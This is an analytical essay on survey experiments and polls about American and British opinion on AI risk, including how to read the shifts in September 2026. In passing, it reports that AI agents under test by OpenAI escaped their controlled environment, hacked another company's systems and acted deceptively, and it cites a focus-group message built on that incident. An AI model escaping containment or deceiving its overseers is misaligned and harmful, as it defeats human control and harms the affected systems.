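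The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after a correction for multiple tests, this last increase could easily be due to chance.

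The evidence on distraction is mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of AI's immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a 95 per cent interval for the third result of about −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction in that sample was small. The two surveys differed, since half of the second sample was British and its members rated only one statement about each kind of risk. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, adds that warnings about extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which an experiment on individual readers can't detect.

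It is less certain that the headlines made anyone more worried. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. All three questions ask people to judge AI, not to say how worried they are. Someone can read five headlines and decide that AI could wipe out humanity, but still think it improbable and feel no more anxious. In all groups, people rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones.

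### Support for regulation

In an early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, participants read just one sentence describing AI as either social progress or a "Pandora's box", and some also saw pictures, including menacing robots from films. The pictures made no difference, and the text made only a small one. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent after the negative sentence, 59 per cent after the positive one and 58 per cent among participants who read neither.

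Longer texts have had larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a mock news article of some 400 words on the risks of AI, a similar one on its benefits, or only a short definition of AI. The article on risks covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. It lowered people's rating of AI's future impact by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points after the article on risks and didn't change detectably after the one on benefits.

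Perceived risk and support for regulation can also respond to different messages. An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested messages about existential risk from AI that appealed to fear, hope or both. The fearful version raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful version raised support for regulation the most, apparently because it also persuaded people that regulation would work. A frightening news story that mentions no remedy may therefore raise perceived risk without much increasing support for any policy.

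*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people, found that participants who became more aware of the risks widely supported government involvement. This is weaker evidence that awareness creates support, because people who already favour regulation may find warnings about AI easier to accept.

The largest experiment on policy dealt with jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The balanced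 version combined the two. In the control group, who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

| Effect compared with no statement, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when explaining why | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition on AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

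The pessimistic statement changed the answer of about one person in 15 on whether politicians should intervene. It did not make people think their own job was at greater risk or more willing to sign a petition. Stated willingness was also a poor guide to signing, since about 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign and only about 3 per cent did. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the effect on actual signing is unknown.

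*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* found a similar gap between beliefs and personal choices. Some of its 993 participants read that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. On average, they had believed that AI improves those skills, but afterwards they believed that it harms them. The difference from the control group was 0.43 standard deviations, a considerable shift. Their demand for AI tools hardly changed, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. Parents may be unwilling to give up a tool while other people's children keep using it. By contrast, managers in the United States and Britain reported much weaker plans to adopt AI after watching a video about it replacing workers, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

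There is less evidence about priorities. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, agreement that AI's existential risk should be a global priority rose to 96 per cent after the talk. But everyone there heard the talk, so there was no comparison group, and people could agree without having to rank AI risk against other problems.

### Tests that compare messages with each other

Campaigners often test messages without a control group. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential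 risk came last. The researchers, who include staff of the campaigning Seismic Foundation, conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

The ranking supports only the conclusion that people find the other themes more compelling. One of the six had to come last even if all of them made people more willing to act, and the top-ranked message may have no effect on anybody. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. The order of the themes is plausible, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones. But headlines about existential risk still changed some of those participants' judgements.

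Focus groups have tested messages that are closer to safety news. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the commercial research firm Engagious, reports on sessions in July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. One message described an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious found that both conservatives and liberals responded well to a case for safety rules that began with current problems such as jobs, went on to this incident and ended with possible catastrophes. People can like a message because it says what they already think, so the dials don't show whether anyone changed their mind. No published experiment seems to have shown a random half of its participants a real report of such an incident and then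 measured their concern about AI.

### Reading in a survey and reading the news

Experiments of this kind make people pay attention. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered every question about the politician's statement. Only 59 per cent did so without a mistake, and the others could reread the statement. Few newspaper readers study an article so closely. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, argues that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are for a similar reason. Outside a survey, people can ignore a chatbot's arguments or never start a political conversation. When Velez tested hidden chatbot persuasion over eight weeks of everyday use, it had little effect. News about AI differs from conversation with a chatbot, but people can skip it just as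 easily.

Forcing people to read can also spoil the randomisation. In the experiment with 400-word articles, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to rush through, so its impatient members stayed in. If impatient people care less about AI, part of the difference between the groups may have nothing to do with the article. Battiston and colleagues' survey may have the same problem. The groups who read a statement ended up 16 to 20 per cent smaller than the control group, perhaps because some people gave up at the comprehension questions.

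Pretreatment has the opposite effect. This is the political scientists' term for what happens when participants have already met the material, or something like it, before the experiment begins. Their views may have changed at the time, and reading it again adds little. If a share *h* of the participants have already heard the news and a second exposure does nothing, the experiment will find

measured effect = (1 − *h*) × *e*,

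where *e* is the effect on someone who hears the news for the first time. With a first-time effect of ten points and 60 per cent of participants already informed, the measured effect is only four points. By 2024, many people in Hoes and Gilardi's control group had probably come across warnings about extinction from AI. Their results therefore measure the effect of five more headlines, which may be smaller than the effect of all the warnings together.

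Kestin and Soares's results fit this account. The less familiar people in their audience were with the subject, the more their estimates tended to shift (a correlation of −0.38). Those who knew the subject may also have started with higher estimates, which would have left them less room to move up.

Participants may also work out what the researcher is looking for and try to be helpful. Somebody who is asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe right after reading five headlines about AI catastrophes can easily guess the purpose of the study. The headlines may also bring the danger to mind, as an earlier question can. Battiston and colleagues found signs of a similar effect. All three of their statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education policies, so reading anything about AI and work may have been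 enough to raise it. Researchers can reduce these problems by giving the control group an article on another aspect of AI, or by asking about AI some days later in a survey that seems unrelated.

Most participants also read only one side. In real life, a warning from a scientist often appears next to a company's reply, and the same person may read about a new cancer test an hour later. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which gave both sides, still raised demand for intervention, but by 4.0 points instead of 6.7. Bad news may therefore outweigh good news of similar length. The 400-word article about risks also had twice the effect of the one about benefits, but nobody in that experiment read both.

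### How long the effect lasts

Most of these researchers questioned people only once, within minutes of the reading. Hoes and Gilardi did not interview their participants again, but Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their original participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, a couple of months after the first survey. By then, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

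This suggests that the effect faded, but the follow-up was too small to show that it had vanished. If the groups kept their original proportions, about 690 people in the follow-up had read the pessimistic statement and about 870 had read none. The margin of error on the difference between them would be nearly five points, so the survey would probably have missed a remaining effect of three points, almost half of the original 6.7. It would have had only about a four-in-five chance of detecting even the full original effect. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the two surveys and could have changed people's views of what politicians should do.

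Studies on other subjects differ widely on how long such effects last. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles changed readers' views on policy, and that roughly half of the effect remained a month later. A team led by Alan Gerber found in 2011 that television advertisements for a candidate for governor of Texas had a strong effect that disappeared within about a week. Readers of an article may learn a fact or an argument that they can use again, while an advertisement may only make a name familiar. Battiston and colleagues make a similar distinction, citing earlier work in which new information had longer-lasting effects than reminders. By that reasoning, a report that an AI system had escaped from a test should have a lasting effect on people who didn't know this could happen, but the effect should fade quickly among those who had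 already read about several such cases.

### From an experiment to a national poll

An experiment measures the effect on people who read the material, but a national poll also includes everyone who didn't. To get from one to the other, multiply the effect on readers (*e*) by the share of the public who see the news (*r*) and the share of the effect that survives until the poll (*s*):

change in the poll = *e* × *r* × *s*.

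Suppose, for example, that an experiment finds that an article about an AI incident raises the share of people who are very concerned by six percentage points. If 30 per cent of the public see the story, national concern just after it appears would be 6 × 0.30 = 1.8 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If half of the effect lasts a month, the difference would then be 6 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.9 points.

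An ordinary poll can't detect a change as small as 0.9 points. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters had a margin of error of 4.2 points. Two such polls have to differ by 5.9 points, more than six times the expected change, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To have a 50% chance of detecting a 0.9-point rise on a question that splits the public in half, a pollster would need about 24,000 people in each poll, and more after weighting. So even if polls show no change a month after an incident, an article may still have affected many of its readers.

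The same calculation can also check large reported shifts. If concern rises by six points and a newspaper credits a single story from a month earlier, then, with the same reach and decay, the story must have raised concern among its readers by 6 / (0.30 × 0.5) = 40 points. None of the experiments on AI has found an effect close to that size. A story that reached almost everybody and had a lasting effect would need to raise concern by only six or seven points, but few stories about AI do both.

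All three numbers are uncertain. People who see a story about AI are probably more interested in the subject than others, so they are more likely to have heard similar news before, and the effect on them may be below six points. But some people who never see the original story hear about it from friends, television or social media.

Similar news stories also recur. If one appeared every month, reached 30 per cent of the public each time and had the same effect as the first, national concern would be 1.8 points higher after one story, 2.7 after two and 3.15 after three. The rise would never exceed 3.6 points, because at that level as much concern would fade between stories as each new one added. Such repeated news could therefore produce a modest rise over a few months, followed by a plateau. For concern to keep rising, the stories would have to reach more people, become more alarming or leave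 a more lasting impression.

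## Polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, alarming news about AI came from several sources within a few weeks, and pollsters responded quickly. At least six American polls and one British poll asked about AI that month. Some reports of the results described growing public alarm and mentioned the warnings alongside it. Few of the polls can show that the warnings changed people's minds, because many of the questions appear to have been new, with no earlier answers to compare.

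### The news and its dates

Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Earlier in September, a researcher at Anthropic left his job because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance of such a threat within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

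By 16 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI (The Express Tribune). President Trump dismissed the warnings about human extinction. He also opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

The news therefore built up over weeks, and no single day in September separates the time before the warnings from the time after. Other AI stories ran during the same period, including mid-September reports in The Express Tribune that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a body to set AI standards and that OpenAI hoped for a $1.2 trillion funding round.

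In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, far more than the 30 per cent reach assumed in the earlier example of an article about an AI incident. If such news raises concern by six points among those who see it, a reach of 69 per cent would raise the national figure by about four points (6 × 0.69). September was therefore a better time than most to detect an effect in ordinary polls. The 69 per cent is probably too high, though, since people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Some people also doubted that the warnings were sincere. In a *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

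### What the polls asked

The table lists the main American results, along with any earlier figure that the pollster or the press gave for the same question. One of these figures comes from YouGov's regular American poll for *The Economist* (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Result | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, by Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | None given |
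| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, online | 39% say AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August |
| *The Economist*/YouGov | 18–21 September | 1,401 registered voters, opt-in | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | Concerns "rising quickly" |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, probability sample | 64% say AI is developing too fast | None given |
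| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | None given |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | 53% expect more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% in March |

In a poll CBS News published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). CBS News (2026) had also polled on AI in May and reported that a majority expected AI to take away jobs, "as was true over the past year". Those steady views on jobs can't serve as a baseline for fear of AI models that act on their own.

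YouGov opened its article on Britons' growing worry about AI by mentioning "a series of warnings" that week. The worry may well have grown, but, as with YouGov's 2023 survey on human extinction, the warnings are a plausible cause only if YouGov had last asked the question shortly before them.

The two most frightening questions in the table, about AI destroying humanity and threatening human survival, have no earlier figure. The two that do are milder, and their answers moved by only two or three points. This is probably because pollsters who start a series in a quiet month ask about general matters such as harm and good. They write new questions about extinction when executives warn that AI could kill everyone and editors want to know what the public thinks. Such news therefore leads to many polls on its subject, but few of them can measure its effect.

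The new questions are still useful for measuring opinion at the time, and in all three polls more people supported slowing or pausing AI development than opposed it. *Politico*'s respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48 to 31 per cent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down, for a total of 77 per cent. Support ranges from 48 to 77 per cent largely because a pause is a stronger measure than a slowdown.

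### A headline without a baseline

Quinnipiac put the 73 per cent at the top of its press release. The release compares answers to the question on harm and good with those from March, but it gives no earlier figure for the question on human survival, which Quinnipiac appears not to have asked before. The 73 per cent alone therefore can't show whether concern changed after the warnings. If 60 per cent had been concerned in August, the warnings may have had a large effect. If the figure had already been 73 per cent, they probably had none, and if it had been 78 per cent, concern would have fallen.

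Comparing Quinnipiac's result with other pollsters' earlier figures does not show a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions and added together different answers. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent would be a fall of three points from the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, in which 76 per cent of voters thought AI could eventually threaten human survival. It would be a rise of 28 points from YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which 45 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race, and a rise of ten from the *Politico* poll two weeks before Quinnipiac's. *Politico*'s 63 per cent consists of 17 per cent who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, and there is no reason why that should be the same threshold as seeing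 a "moderate risk".

Identical figures can also mislead. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 73 per cent said that it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. The figure of 73 per cent appeared three times in ten days, but the results do not confirm one another because the questions measured fear, blame and a choice between two goals.

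Quinnipiac can partly make up for the missing baseline by asking the question again. If concern about human survival falls to 60 per cent by spring 2027, it was probably higher than usual in September 2026. The warnings might have raised it temporarily, though a later event could also have reassured people. If the figure stays at 73 per cent, either concern was already that high before the warnings or the warnings raised it permanently, and a second poll won't show which.

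### "Rising quickly" or "little changed"

YouGov and Reuters reported rising concern in the same month that Quinnipiac reported little change. The reports could differ because of chance, the questions, the dates compared or the samples.

Chance alone could explain the difference between Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac. Each Reuters/Ipsos poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the change from August to September has a margin of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The true change lies between a fall of about one point and a rise of about seven. Quinnipiac's margin was 3.3 points in March. If it was the same in September, the change from March to September has a margin of 4.7 points, and the true change lies between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. A rise of one or two points in the public's negative views would fit both ranges.

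One pollster found a rise of three points and the other a fall of two, a difference of five points. The margin of error on that difference is √(4.2² + 4.7²), or 6.3 points. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, even though one led to a headline about a "new high" and the other was described as "little changed".

The "new high" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because new highs are common in a short series of polls. Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, so if it has asked monthly, September's poll was the seventh. Even if opinion had not changed since March, each of the seven polls would have been equally likely to show the highest figure. September's would therefore have had about a one in seven chance of setting a new high, or slightly less allowing for ties.

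Another reason to expect different results is that the polls ask different questions. Reuters/Ipsos asks about AI's current impact on society, while Quinnipiac asks how AI will affect people's own daily lives. News of escaped AI agents and departing researchers could worsen someone's view of AI's effect on society without making them expect harm in their own life. YouGov asks how serious AI's risks are, which is even closer to the subject of the warnings, so its results might well have shifted more.

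The comparisons also start at different dates, March for Quinnipiac and August for Reuters/Ipsos. If concern eased over the spring and summer and then rose again in September, Quinnipiac would find no change over the whole period, while Reuters/Ipsos would find a rise over the last month. The published results are consistent with this pattern but don't favour it. Since September's 39 per cent was a record, the Reuters/Ipsos figure for March can't have been higher. If it was 37 or 38 per cent, Reuters could have compared September with March and described the result as little changed.

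YouGov changed its sample from adult citizens to registered voters between August and September. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,592 adult citizens on 28–31 August and 1,469 registered voters on 4–8 September. The polls of 18–21 September and early October also covered registered voters. The reason was presumably the congressional elections on 3 November, when voters' opinions matter more to the poll's audience. A comparison between a summer poll and a September poll in this series therefore compares two different populations, unless YouGov reanalyses the earlier data for registered voters only.

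The possible error is easy to work out. Suppose three quarters of adult citizens are registered, and 45 per cent of them call AI's risks very serious, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. Among all adult citizens the share is

0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 35 = 42.5 per cent.

Moving from adult citizens to registered voters would then raise the result by 2.5 points even if nobody changed their mind. That is too small to explain a large rise, but it is about the size of the rise Reuters/Ipsos reported. If unregistered people are more worried than registered voters, the switch would instead hide part of a real rise.

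Chance is enough to explain the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac results. For YouGov, the question asked and the period compared are more likely to matter. For example, YouGov found in September that liberals had become much more worried about AI ending humanity, but it was comparing 2026 with 2023, so the finding can't measure the response to a month's news.

### Seventy-one per cent in May, 64 per cent in September

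In May 2026, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In late September, after the warnings, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. It would be a mistake for a journalist to report from these two polls that support for a slower pace had dropped by seven points just as the companies themselves began to call for one. A journalist who checked the margins of error would not catch the mistake. The Economist/YouGov (2026) puts its margin for May at 3.5 points and Labow puts AP-NORC's at 2.9, so the margin on the difference is about 4.5 points, and the seven-point difference is well outside it.

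Three weeks after finding 71 per cent, YouGov asked what it called a similar question and found only 65 per cent (YouGov 2026). YouGov found 63 per cent in late July, the same figure Pew Research Center found in February.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder | Too fast, leaving out the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
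| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, late July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, late September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

In YouGov's early May poll, the three answers add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option. Three weeks later, 12 per cent gave none of the three answers. If half of them would have said "too fast" when they had to choose, the share giving that answer would have stayed at 71 per cent. The six-point fall probably came from the change in answer options, and opinion may not have changed.

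AP-NORC's published figures also include almost no unsure respondents, so its 64 per cent should be compared with 71 per cent, not 65. On that comparison, the share answering "too fast" again seems to have fallen. But AP-NORC also found that 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly, four times as many as in any of the other polls. Nothing in the news that September would have caused such an increase. It is more likely that AP-NORC's question or sample draws more people away from "too fast". Its question was about AI technology in the United States, and its sample, unlike YouGov's, was a probability sample.

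Leaving out the unsure doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes they would divide like everyone else. Had Pew pressed its unsure respondents to choose, the share saying "too fast" could have been anywhere from 63 per cent, if they had all chosen "about right", to 79 per cent, if they had all chosen "too fast". AP-NORC's result lies within that range, so even comparing two probability samples can't show whether the share fell.

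A writer could instead choose July's 63 per cent as the baseline and report that AP-NORC had found a rise of one point. This comparison is no better than the first, although its result looks reasonable. To measure a trend on this question, AP-NORC, Pew or YouGov would have to repeat its own wording with the same kind of sample. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI again from 2 to 5 October, but it surveyed registered voters, so its overall figure is not directly comparable with those from the summer.

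### Comparing interviews just before and just after an event

If an event happens while a survey is under way, researchers can measure the effect of the news without a baseline from an earlier poll by comparing people who answered just before the event with those who answered just after it. Both groups come from the same sample and answer the same questions in the same order, which removes most of the difficulties above. The study of Donald Trump's conviction did this within a panel study, but the method also works in an ordinary survey. The political scientists Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández set out its conditions in 2020 and called it the "unexpected event during survey" design.

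In the earlier notation, researchers observe *Y*(1), the attitude with the event, for the late group and *Y*(0), the attitude without it, for the early group. The difference between the two averages is

(late *Y*(1) − late *Y*(0)) + (late *Y*(0) − early *Y*(0)).

The first bracket is the effect of the event on the people who answered late. The second is how much the groups would have differed without the event. Nobody can observe this difference, because nobody knows what the late group would have said in that case. The design works if the second bracket is zero, which depends on two assumptions.

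One assumption is ignorability, which means that whether people answered before or after the event is unrelated to their attitudes. But people who answer a survey on the first day differ from those who need three reminders. Suppose 60 per cent of early respondents but only 40 per cent of late ones are over 50, and that 45 per cent of people over 50 are very concerned about AI, compared with 35 per cent of younger people. Without the event, 41 per cent of the early group and 39 per cent of the late group would be very concerned, so an event that raised concern by two percentage points would seem to have had no effect.

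Researchers can check whether the two groups differ by comparing their ages, education, party and past votes, and can weight the groups to match. They can't check characteristics that they didn't record. The event may also change who is willing to answer, as happened after a 2012 presidential debate. One sign of this is a sudden change in the number or kind of people who respond.

The other assumption, excludability, is that nothing apart from the event changed the answers between the early and late interviews. If an AI company announces thousands of job cuts the day after a safety warning, the late group has heard both, and the design can't separate their effects. A gradual trend that began before the warning causes the same problem.

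Several checks can reveal when this assumption fails. Researchers can pick a false event date a few days before the real one, when nobody had heard the news, and compare interviews on either side of it. If concern rises there too, it was probably already rising before the event. They can also look at answers the news shouldn't affect, such as views on the death penalty, and doubt the assumption if those change. Or they can keep only interviews from a day or two on each side of the event, which leaves less time for anything else to happen, but the smaller sample has a larger margin of error.

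Sample size is a serious limitation in any case. If an event divides a sample into two equal halves, the margin of error on the difference between them is twice the margin for the whole sample. AP-NORC's September poll has a margin of 2.9 points, so if a major warning had come halfway through it, the margin on the before-and-after difference would have been 5.8 points. A four-point effect, the size suggested by the earlier calculation, would usually have gone undetected.

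None of the September polls seems suitable for this comparison. *Politico* conducted its interviews over three days, Reuters/Ipsos over four and AP-NORC over five, and all of them began after the warnings had started. The warnings also came in stages. Someone interviewed on 13 September might have known about the hacking incident and the researcher's resignation but not about every executive's statement. The comparison would therefore measure only the effect of later news on people who had already heard a good deal.

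A survey conducted over a longer period would be better suited. Neither round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel study includes September, but each ran over parts of two months. If an important AI incident became public during such a round, researchers with the date of each interview could compare people interviewed before and after it. A pollster could also prepare for the next incident by interviewing 200 people about AI every day. Ten days after an event, it would have 2,000 interviews from before and 2,000 from after, giving a margin of error of about three points on the difference, before weighting. The daily figures would also show whether opinion was already changing before the event.

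### Other reasons for a rise

Even a well-measured rise between August and September could have causes other than the warnings. It could continue a trend that was already under way. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's 11-point rise on harm in March, and Semafor reported Gallup's eight-point rise in July, both before the warnings. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI had grown from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, just before the warnings.

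These trends allow a rough estimate of what the September polls would have shown without the warnings. Rutgers' measure rose by about half a point a month and Quinnipiac's by one point a month. If the Reuters/Ipsos figure was rising at a similar rate, between half a point and one point of its three-point rise would have happened anyway. Quinnipiac's own figure was 55 per cent in March and would have reached 61 per cent by September at its earlier rate, but the September result was 53 per cent. The earlier rise had evidently stopped, or had partly reversed before something pushed the figure up again. One reading in March and one in September are not enough to tell which happened.

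AI was also in the news for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. Reuters and Fortune both mention the dispute over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, which had become an election issue. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed building one in their community, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that electricity costs were the most common reason, ahead of water use. Someone who objects to AI because of their electricity bill can tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI has a negative impact on society, and campaign advertisements in September would have reminded many people of that complaint.

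The campaign may also have influenced people through party cues, the signals from politicians that supporters use to form opinions. Trump's opposition to a slowdown gave Republicans a reason to think AI was not moving too fast and Democrats a reason to think it was. If both groups followed such cues, their shifts in opinion would have partly cancelled out in the overall result, and "little changed" would conceal a growing partisan division.

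Polls offer some evidence of a growing partisan division, but it started before September. On YouGov's question about the pace of AI, the gap between Democrats and Republicans who said "too quickly" was five points at the beginning of June (71 against 66 per cent) and 12 points in late July (68 against 56). AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in late September (76 against 54), though on a different question. If each party made up a third of YouGov's samples of about 1,600, the gap would have to change by roughly 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the seven-point increase is weak evidence of a real shift. The larger gap in September could come from AP-NORC's wording, Trump's statements or the warnings themselves, which Democrats may have been more willing to believe.

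Republicans may have been taking their cue from Trump, but many had not fully adopted his position. In late September more than half still thought AI was developing too fast. In *Politico*'s poll, 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters, and 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted a pause. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Party loyalty may matter more as the parties' positions become clearer, but in September 2026 a large minority of each party's supporters still took the other side.

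### How much September changed, and for how long

A pollster needs at least three comparable readings to show that a rise lasted: one before the warnings, one just after them and one some time later. Reuters/Ipsos is best placed to provide them because it has asked the same question since March. A single reading in October would not be enough. If the true figure rose from 36 to 39 per cent in September and stayed there, a later poll with a three-point margin could easily show 37 or 41, and journalists could report that the alarm had faded or was still growing.

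On 5 November, YouGov asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), a question it had also asked before the warnings. Repeating a question allows a better comparison than asking a new one, but in spring it followed a list of feelings in a long survey about AI, while in November it was one of YouGov's daily questions. Roser's mid-November comparison of five surveys can't settle whether attitudes changed after the warnings, since at least four of the five took place before September.

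The clearest evidence will probably come from pollsters who asked no new questions in September. Gallup, Pew and Annenberg each surveyed a probability sample between May and July 2026, using established question wording. When they repeat those questions, they will be able to measure the net change since then, and Annenberg could also count how many of the 1,241 people it has already interviewed twice have changed their answers. These comparisons will be a good measure of whether Americans became more worried, but they will show little about why, because they will span many months that include the election and other events.

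For now, the September polls give firm evidence of Americans' views after the warnings but only modest evidence of how those views changed. Most Americans saw some risk of catastrophe from AI, and many more favoured slowing its development than opposed it. On the one question asked in both August and September, negative views rose by three points, give or take four. This rules out a sudden ten-point jump in general hostility to AI with some confidence, but not a five-point rise, which would be about 13 million adults. No published pair of polls from those weeks measures fear of extinction separately, so it may have changed by more than five points or not at all.

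## What people say and do without being prompted

In late September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, Ortutay and Sanders reported. Earlier that month, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering them a list. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 per cent gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", the closest one to AI.

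AP-NORC measured people's attitude to a subject it had raised, while Gallup measured salience, which is how readily a subject comes to mind and how high it ranks among people's priorities without prompting. A politician deciding whether to spend a year on an AI bill has reason to care about both.

### Worry and priority

When a poll lists possible problems with AI, people can report worrying about nearly all of them. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* describes an October 2025 survey that showed 403 Americans 16 such problems. The average response was at least "somewhat concerned" for every problem except the possibility that AI itself might suffer. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. That could reflect a general unease about AI, or just a habit of picking high answers.

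A person's top issue depends on how much they worry about other issues, so it can stay the same while their worry about AI rises. Suppose a woman's worry about prices is 8 on a ten-point scale and her worry about AI is 5. After a year of alarming news, her worry about AI reaches 7. A pollster who asks her about AI will record a rise, but one who asks for her top issue will hear "prices" both times. If prices then settle and her worry about them drops to 6, AI becomes her top issue, even though her worry about AI is still 7.

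Gallup's polls show worry rising while the public's priorities barely change. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. People may also rank problems differently when asked what they fear than when asked what matters most. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of running short of money in future. But in Gallup's September poll, 13 per cent named inflation or the cost of living as the country's main problem, many times the share who named technology.

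A question that allows only one priority has the opposite fault: it misses serious worries. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts chose AI as the issue Congress should put first, and 1 per cent chose housing. Two months later, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that a large majority of Americans were very concerned about the cost of housing, and 49 per cent were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Some of the voters in Navigator's survey who chose other issues must therefore have cared about housing too, and the same is true of AI.

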